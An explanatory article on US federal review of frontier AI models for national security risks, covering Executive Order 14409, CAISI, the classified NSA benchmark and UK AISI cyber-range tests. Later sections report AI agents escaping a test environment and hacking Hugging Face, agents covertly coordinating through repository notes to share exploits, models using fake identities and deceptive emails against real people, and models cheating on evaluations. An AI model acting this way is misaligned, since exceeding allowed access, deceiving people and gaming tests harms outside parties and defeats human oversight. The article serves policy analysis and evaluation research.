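# Voluntary and mandatory federal review of advanced AI models for national security risks

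## How the US government came to test AI models before release

Since 2024, a small office in the US Commerce Department has tested some of the most capable AI models before their public release. Developers participate by agreement, because no statute requires them to submit their models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave intelligence and cybersecurity agencies a leading role in the testing and kept it voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to take two models off the market. Officials, companies and legislators have argued since then over how voluntary the review is in practice and whether Congress should make it mandatory.

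### Models, tests and legal instruments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The same model can draft a contract, write software, answer questions about virology and, since about the spring of 2026, find and exploit security holes that human experts have missed. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which together determine what the model produces for a given input.

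What any review can achieve depends heavily on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can add a filter, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall it. If testers find something alarming a week after release, the developer can still change a closed model but can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

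A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding a known flaw in a piece of software, and count how often it succeeds. Red-teaming is less structured. Testers act as adversaries and look for harmful outputs or ways around the model's safeguards.

Apart from the Constitution, statutes passed by Congress are the only source of federal power over a private company. An agency can write a regulation where a statute allows it, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, and the regulation then binds companies as law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies. It affects a company only through a power that a statute already grants, and the next president can revoke it. The June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), closes with the usual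 provisions that agencies must act within existing law and that nobody gains a right to sue under the order.

Five federal bodies recur throughout:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, breaks codes, eavesdrops on foreign communications and hacks foreign networks.
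- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy. Sean Cairncross heads it.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and the like.
- The Treasury is there mainly because of the banks. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also points to the personal part that its secretary, Scott Bessent, had played in dealing with AI developers.

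### Promises and a reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House to put their models through internal and external security testing before release. They faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

Three months later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which had legal force. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under that law, the Commerce Department was to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security, for example by making it much easier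 for non-experts to build biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

The duty to report began before training, when nobody could yet observe those abilities in the model. The order therefore used the amount of computation as a stand-in, since a company can calculate it in advance. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, who owned the weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their own red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

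The duty took effect in January 2024. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The order fell short of this goal. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests, so two reports might not be comparable. The duty also gave officials only documents about a model, with no access to the model itself and no power to delay its release.

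Trump rescinded Biden's order, then about a year old, within hours of returning to office in January 2025. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that he counted the reporting requirement among his predecessor's most "radical practices". Three days after the inauguration, he signed an order against what remained of Biden's AI policies (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*).

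### The testing office that survived

The testing agreements outlasted the order because they never depended on the reporting duty. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up at NIST, announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). However, it continued to test models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The trade publication MeriTalk treats the 2024 agreements as the foundation of everything CAISI has signed since.

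On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the best public description of the testing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified premises. The same release named CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

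That standing looked shaky within a week. By May 11 the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website, and neither it nor the White House answered when Rozen asked why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had come from Anthropic, left after four days, reportedly under pressure, and another director left after three months (CyberScoop, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). In June Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

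Another, more respectable reason to look beyond CAISI was that its experts do not necessarily have access to classified information and may lack the advanced hacking expertise found elsewhere in the government (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). These limitations had not mattered much until April 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. The company gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a short list of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could secure their software. It held the model back from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

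Three days later Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called finance leaders together to discuss what the model could do to the banking system, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. On April 17 Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" following a quarrel over military uses of its models. Meanwhile the NSA had begun testing Mythos, several people familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026).

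Until then the administration had left AI developers largely alone. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes) dates the change to the unveiling of Mythos. GZERO Media gives voters' souring on AI as a second motive. That may help explain why the idea of review survived its setback in May, but the timing of the first moves suggests that Mythos prompted them.

### The May draft and the June order

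By early May officials agreed that something should happen but disagreed about almost everything else, beginning with who should do the testing. Lawfare reported that Cairncross had proposed an evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department resisted. One person described the contest as a "knife fight" to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

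They also disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before it can be sold. Wiles publicly rebuked him. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, citing Politico, describes three camps: David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, wanted as little interference as possible; the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos; and Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily let the government see their models first. Outside the administration, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president signed a letter asking for compulsory testing and approval.

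The Wiles and Bessent version became the draft. On May 19 the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on it, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The full text soon leaked and appears in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other outside partners. A separate clause ruled out interpreting the order as authority for compulsory licensing.

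Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some executives were already in the air. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks had phoned him. According to Politico's account, as summarised by Kahn, Sacks feared that companies would come to treat the voluntary review as a licence they had to wait for, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke to Trump in the same few hours, and Semafor credits all three men with stopping the order. Musk denied this, writing that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign.

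OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the scheme, and some of the companies in the talks objected mainly to the length of the window, preferring something like 14 days to 90. Their complaint was reasonable, because developers had recently released six models in three months, as one critic of the draft pointed out. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, accept that a company that takes part will release its models later than one that doesn't. But they argue that if the order were cancelled, officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

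The order was revived within twelve days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross, with help from executives at several of the largest AI firms. The executives told the administration that their models kept getting more powerful and that it could not put the matter off forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. That night Trump approved a version with a 30-day window, and he signed it the next day without a ceremony.

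The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the leaked May draft and the signed order. The window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce now stood above the director of NIST in the chain of consultation. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with more than that, including the language against licensing, which it attributes to him and Hassett's deputy Ryan Baasch. But that sentence appears word for word in the May draft, so if Sacks and Baasch won it, they did so before the cancelled ceremony. The texts support the conclusion of Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, since Trump signed practically the same document.

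The June order did not settle the dispute between agencies either. Several of them still share responsibility, and much of the industry would rather deal with CAISI alone, as the California broadcaster KEYT reported over the summer.

### From voluntary testing to compulsory approval

Government review of AI models ranges from voluntary testing to compulsory approval. A company can legally refuse voluntary testing. Under compulsory reporting, it must tell the government what it is building and what its own tests found, but it still decides when to release the model. Under compulsory approval, it cannot legally release the model until the government consents.

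Nearly all federal measures so far have been voluntary: the 2023 promises, the agreements of 2024 and May 2026, and the June order. The one exception is Biden's reporting requirement, which falls between voluntary and mandatory review. Hassett's FDA comparison and the Bannon letter pointed toward mandatory review, which no US administration has imposed by executive order.

How much a company must do is a separate question from how much the government gets to see. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the June order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). He was only partly right, because Trump's officials had kept and extended the voluntary agreements. Biden's order compelled companies to hand over paperwork,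 while the agreements gave government testers access to the model itself, sometimes with its safeguards off.

In the spring of 2026, while the May draft was still under discussion, the White House blocked Anthropic from letting more companies use Mythos. Press reports that Kahn cites say the decision was made on national security grounds. Officials did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, which Kahn describes as almost as capable. Kahn calls the treatment of Mythos an "ad hoc licensing process". It fits nowhere on the range above, because Congress had passed no licensing law and the administration had not yet issued even a voluntary framework.

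## What the June 2026 order asks for and which models it covers

Executive Order 14409 fills three pages of the Federal Register and mostly concerns cyber defence and the prosecution of hackers. Only section 3 covers the review of AI models. Its first paragraph sets up a test, its second lists what developers may do, and its third repeats the licensing disclaimer from the May draft.

### The benchmark and the NSA's decision

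Section 3(a) of the order requires the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) to build, within 60 days, a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. The departments must also choose a threshold, and a model that reaches it can become a "covered frontier model".

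The director of the NSA makes the final determination, though the order's phrase "such a determination" could mean either the choice of the threshold or the verdict on a particular model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and others in the Defense Department. The order does not list the Commerce Department, although its testing office, CAISI, had more experience testing unreleased models than most of the government. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the preference for an intelligence agency over a civilian body "a significant institutional choice".

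The order does not define a covered frontier model, as *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out. Which models are covered depends on a benchmark and a threshold, both of which are part of a classified process. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies could run the test themselves. Under the order, however, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider getting security clearances for the staff who will work with the testers.

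Designation places no duty on the developer, but the order uses it in section 2, which directs CISA to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models "where appropriate" so that they can find security vulnerabilities in their own systems.

### What a developer may do

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to select the trusted partners, the organisations that will use the model before the public does.

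The order's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service reads it this way, as do Levi and colleagues, who expect a narrower release to partners after the government gets access. The word "other" suggests that the drafters considered the government the first trusted partner. Many accounts misstate when the period ends. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for instance, says that companies submit models up to 30 days before public release.

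The difference affects when customers get the model. Suppose a developer wants a group of banks and software companies to have a new model on October 1. Government testers can start on September 1. The public might get the model two weeks or two months after the partners do, because the order sets no limit on the partner stage. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on June 26, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and to the public on July 9. A company that follows the whole sequence could therefore wait up to 30 days, plus the length of the partner stage, before releasing a model to the public.

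The order also specifies no outcome for the 30-day period. It sets no passing standard, and if testers find a model alarming, the developer may still lawfully release it the next day unless an agency has separate power to stop it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the order also doesn't define when the period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it ends. Without a defined starting point, the limit of "up to 30 days" is hard to enforce.

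### The disclaimer and the powers it leaves alone

Section 3(c) bars any reading of section 3 that would authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models.

Commentators disagree about how much this disclaimer gives up. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats it as the most important clause in the order and says it "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up a permit system, since the order invokes no statute that would support one and the courts would quickly have blocked it. Just Security has the better argument, so the disclaimer gives up no power that Trump had.

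The clause also covers only what section 3 authorises. Its text refers to "this section", although the White House fact sheet presents it as a statement about the whole order. Section 5 preserves the authority that departments and agencies already have by law, including any power to restrict products. The Commerce Department relied on this kind of power when it used export controls against two Anthropic models on June 12.

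Section 5 also rules out suing the government under the order, so a developer could not enforce the disclaimer in section 3(c) by itself. If officials started to treat the review as a licence, the developer would have to show in court that they had broken some other law. The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, but enforceable protection must come from a contract or an existing statute. Ropes & Gray therefore advise developers to scrutinise the terms before they opt in.

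### What is known about the framework

The order left the working details to the framework, which agencies had to finish by August 1. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they met the deadline. On August 4, officials went through the document with company staff at the White House. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) also lists Google.

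The White House has not published the framework and did not let the people at the meeting scan or photograph it, Axios reported in September. Almost everything outsiders know about it therefore comes from unnamed people describing it from memory. Their accounts agree on the main points but may get the exact wording wrong.

According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports a narrower definition, which covers closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. A model that is dangerous in some other way could be covered under the first definition but not the second. The narrower definition fits the order better, since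 section 3(a) mentions only cyber capabilities. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) also describes tests of hacking ability.

All these accounts exclude open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption. The exemption is an addition to the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models. It may not last, because officials told the companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

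Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible and said that people from various parts of the administration would review them. Testers would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way.

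The biggest developers had some influence on the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent back joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But Semafor wrote on the day of the meeting that these companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be true if the companies had seen the draft but not the final version.

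The public does not know what tasks the benchmark contains, where the threshold is or how much a developer learns about its own score. Axios' sources said in September that more basic matters were still unclear even to companies, including how to approach the government, who reviews the models and how to define a covered one. One source summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean". By mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question nobody had publicly answered.

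### A secret test or a public number

Biden's 2023 order had used a public number, 10^26 training operations. De Mooy finds the same figure in a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and in a California bill, SB 1047, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. A developer can work out beforehand on which side of such a line a model will fall. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data (a token is a word or part of a word). A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about

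6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which puts it just over the American line.

Computation is only a rough guide to danger. The threshold catches a huge model that is mediocre at hacking and misses a small one that is very good at it. De Mooy explains that the threshold is likely to miss more models over time because developers can arrange their training to stay under it, better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation, and further training after the main run can add a lot of ability with little extra computation. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2026, which is half the threshold, and would be just as good at hacking.

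A capability test directly measures the ability that worries officials. The NYU Stern Center calls this a sturdier foundation for review than Biden's order had, and for hacking that seems right. The results can still be wrong. Testers underestimate a model if they give it too little time or the wrong tools, and their score may no longer hold once the developer trains the model further. De Mooy adds that testing a single model can miss what several models do together when they share tools and memory. The test can also flag products that few people would want to delay. A tool built for defenders would score highly too, because finding a flaw is the first step towards fixing it.

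Another problem with the reported definition is that "state-of-the-art" is a comparison with other models and changes whenever a better one appears, while the order's word "threshold" suggests a fixed level of ability. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April because of what it could do to banks and software. If another company reaches the same level a year later, after the leading models have improved, its model can do the same damage but is not covered. A fixed threshold would cover that model, but it would eventually cover almost every new model, including cheap ones, and the NSA would have to raise it or test far more of them. The reported definition keeps the workload small by covering only the leading models.

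Some developers can predict more easily than others whether their models will be covered. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that the most powerful models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably fall under it, so those companies hardly need to see the benchmark. The classified threshold is a bigger problem for Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which the same people thought might not have to take part. Section 3(b) allows companies to ask about a model while they are developing it, but officials have told them that they prefer to see models close to release. A company could therefore find out that its model is covered after it has planned the launch.

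De Mooy thinks developers should be able to predict whether a model will be covered before they finish training it, and she points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that trigger its export rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests the same split for AI, with a public screen based on computation or broad types of capability, followed by a classified test. Campus Technology raises the concern that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, but De Mooy's proposal doesn't require anyone to publish the benchmark tasks. Developers would learn a good deal from a description such as "models that can break into a defended company network without human help", and it would be of almost no use to attackers.

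### Four test cases

The table applies the two kinds of threshold to four models. The middle column is based on the text of the order, and the last column is based on press accounts of the framework.

| Model | Public threshold of 10^26 operations | The order | The framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, strong at hacking | Covered if large enough | Covered | Covered |
| Model strong only in biology | Covered if large enough | Not covered | Probably not covered |
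| Chinese open-weight model, some months behind | Covered if large enough, but hard to enforce | Could be designated, but review needs the developer's consent | Not covered |
| Unreleased model used inside the company | Covered before training starts | Developer may ask | Unlikely to be reviewed until close to release |

The framework works well for a closed model that is strong at hacking, the kind that prompted the order. The developer holds the weights, the government can test the model before anyone else has access, and partners can repair their systems before the public release. It is less clear how the framework applies to updates. According to the Politico report, the three leading companies asked for freedom to continue A/B testing during development, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares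 the results. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the permission covers versions that real customers use. If it does, some of the public could be using a new model before the government has finished testing it.

The order does not cover a model that is strong only in biology, because section 3(a) covers only cyber capabilities. A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses could have come under the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models. The gap is smaller for general-purpose models, which tend to gain skill in biology and hacking together. The NSA may well designate such a model for its hacking, but the designation would not require anyone to test its skill in biology. CAISI could do so under its own agreements, which do not depend on the NSA's definition. The phrase "national security risks" in Axios' version might also cover biology, but the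 phrase is undefined and the document is unpublished, so it is a weak basis for expecting a test.

The order alone does not exclude a Chinese open-weight model some months behind the leaders. The NSA could download it, run the benchmark and find that it passes the threshold, without asking its developer for anything. But that finding would have no effect, because all three options in section 3(b) depend on a developer who wants to cooperate, and the model would already be public. Ropes & Gray expect foreign developers to have trouble at home if they hand models to an American intelligence agency. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two leading Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

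A mandatory review would face much the same problem. Congress could forbid American companies to host or use an unreviewed Chinese model, but it could not stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing one. The administration has considered measures aimed at use instead. Axios lists a rule that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, a listing that would block access without a licence, and an official advisory against using the models.

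The Chinese models limit what the review of closed models can achieve. A 30-day window and a partner stage give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get equally good tools. If an open-weight model of similar ability appears a few months later, defenders have only those few months, however carefully the government tested the American model.

Developers of American open-weight models, by contrast, are within the government's reach, and many would probably cooperate. Axios reports that the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted "once they've been released". Before release, however, the developer still holds the only copy of the weights, so a warning from testers could change the outcome. The exemption therefore excludes from review the models for which early testing is most useful. Dahlkamp and colleagues give the main argument for the exemption, which is that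 open models do not yet match the best closed ones. That supports setting a threshold that open models would not currently reach, but it doesn't justify a blanket exemption. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that exempt models might still face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

Opinions differ on who gains from the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thinks the exemption could help Chinese companies. Nolan found that some open-weight developers think it puts them at a disadvantage, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

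**An unreleased model that the company uses itself.** In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. According to Rozen, an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face later attributed 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13 to two OpenAI models.

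The OpenAI case involved at least one unreleased model. According to Nolan, who relays an account of a conference talk by OpenAI's researchers, it began in early May, when agents struggling with their security tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time they used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work. De Mooy had a similar problem in mind when she warned that testing one model at a time misses what a group of them can do.

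A review tied to release comes too late for such cases. The trouble at OpenAI began before Trump signed the order, but the finished framework would probably not have caught it either. Section 3(b) lets a developer ask about a model under development, but the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release to partners, and the framework reportedly favours models that are nearly ready to launch. A company can use a model internally for months before the 30 days begin, and they never begin if it doesn't plan to release the model.

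Axios reported that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government tested it. It may equally mean government employees, because the order lists protection against insider risk among the conditions for the government's access. Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would close only part of the gap, because it would last a month at most and start after the company had already used the model freely.

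Biden's reporting duty would have required companies to tell officials that a large model was coming, but it would not have let officials inspect the model or the environment in which it ran. A mandatory review that starts at release would miss internal use, as the voluntary one does. A law meant to cover internal use would have to begin with training or with the first use inside the company. It would also have to test more than hacking skill. A benchmark can measure whether a model can break into a network, but the July breaches also depended on whether the companies' test environments could contain their agents.

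Government testers face that problem too. In July the British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity evaluations, Nolan reports. The actions included using fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. American testers may have to take similar risks if they want to measure a model's full capabilities. The framework contains no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release, whether at a company or an agency, according to Axios. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

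## What government testers can learn in thirty days

The American benchmark is classified, so the public cannot see how testers use the 30 days the order allows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several of the same companies by voluntary agreement, publishes far more. In November 2026 it spent four days testing an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. That test is the best public guide to what the American testers could learn in 30 days.

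### Getting the right version of the model

A tester with ordinary access uses a model as a customer would and gets the same refusals. Testers therefore also ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the trained refusals.

Refusals can hide much of a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores are above OpenAI's warning threshold of 36%, which it based on the results of 12 experts with doctorates. If the threshold had been 55%, a tester who counted refusals as failures would have wrongly concluded that the model was below it. On a test of protein function, however, a helpful-only version did slightly worse than the normal model (0.35 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect), so testers do best to test both versions.

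Testers also need to try the model with its safeguards on, because that is how the public will get it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But a fixed set of tricks is a fairly mild test because, as CAISI points out, real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target. CAISI worked with AISI, several AI developers and the security company Gray Swan to analyse a public competition in which people attacked real models.

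Scores alone can mislead, so testers also want internal documents and full records of each attempt. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI found that in one task the model had failed to exploit the flaw it was given and had instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated the score. It also built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. An outside tester could do this only with reliable information about the training data. OpenAI retired a biology test after finding in the records that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting that each question had a single right answer.

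### Drawing out full ability

Elicitation is the term evaluators use for getting a model to perform as well as it can. They give the model suitable tools, try different instructions and allow it enough time to work.

AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changes how capable a model looks and how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. In February 2026 it estimated the growth of hacking ability using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the November test used 73.1 million tokens. Under the February limit, testers would have stopped that run after about 3% of those tokens and recorded a failure.

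Testers can also overestimate a model. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so someone has to check that a model solved the intended problem rather than finding a shortcut. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work through the records, but people still have to interpret them.

### AISI's hardest simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model attacks on its own. In The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier ranges, the model must complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network whose designers left a way in. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

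Zero Energy, the range AISI used in November, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated administrator workstation, and attack-detection software on the machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI gave the models a connection to the network but no login credentials, and told them only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section.

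AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer models succeeded in every completed run. The table also includes figures from Zorz and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
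| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect than GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which many headlines used. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence despite the small sample. If the model's true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

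The conditions were easier for the models than those in a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The automated security software was running, but no team watched for intruders. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking in, so in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they are inside than of whether they can get in, and it did not measure whether they could avoid human defenders.

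The easy conditions don't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on the same range, though AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

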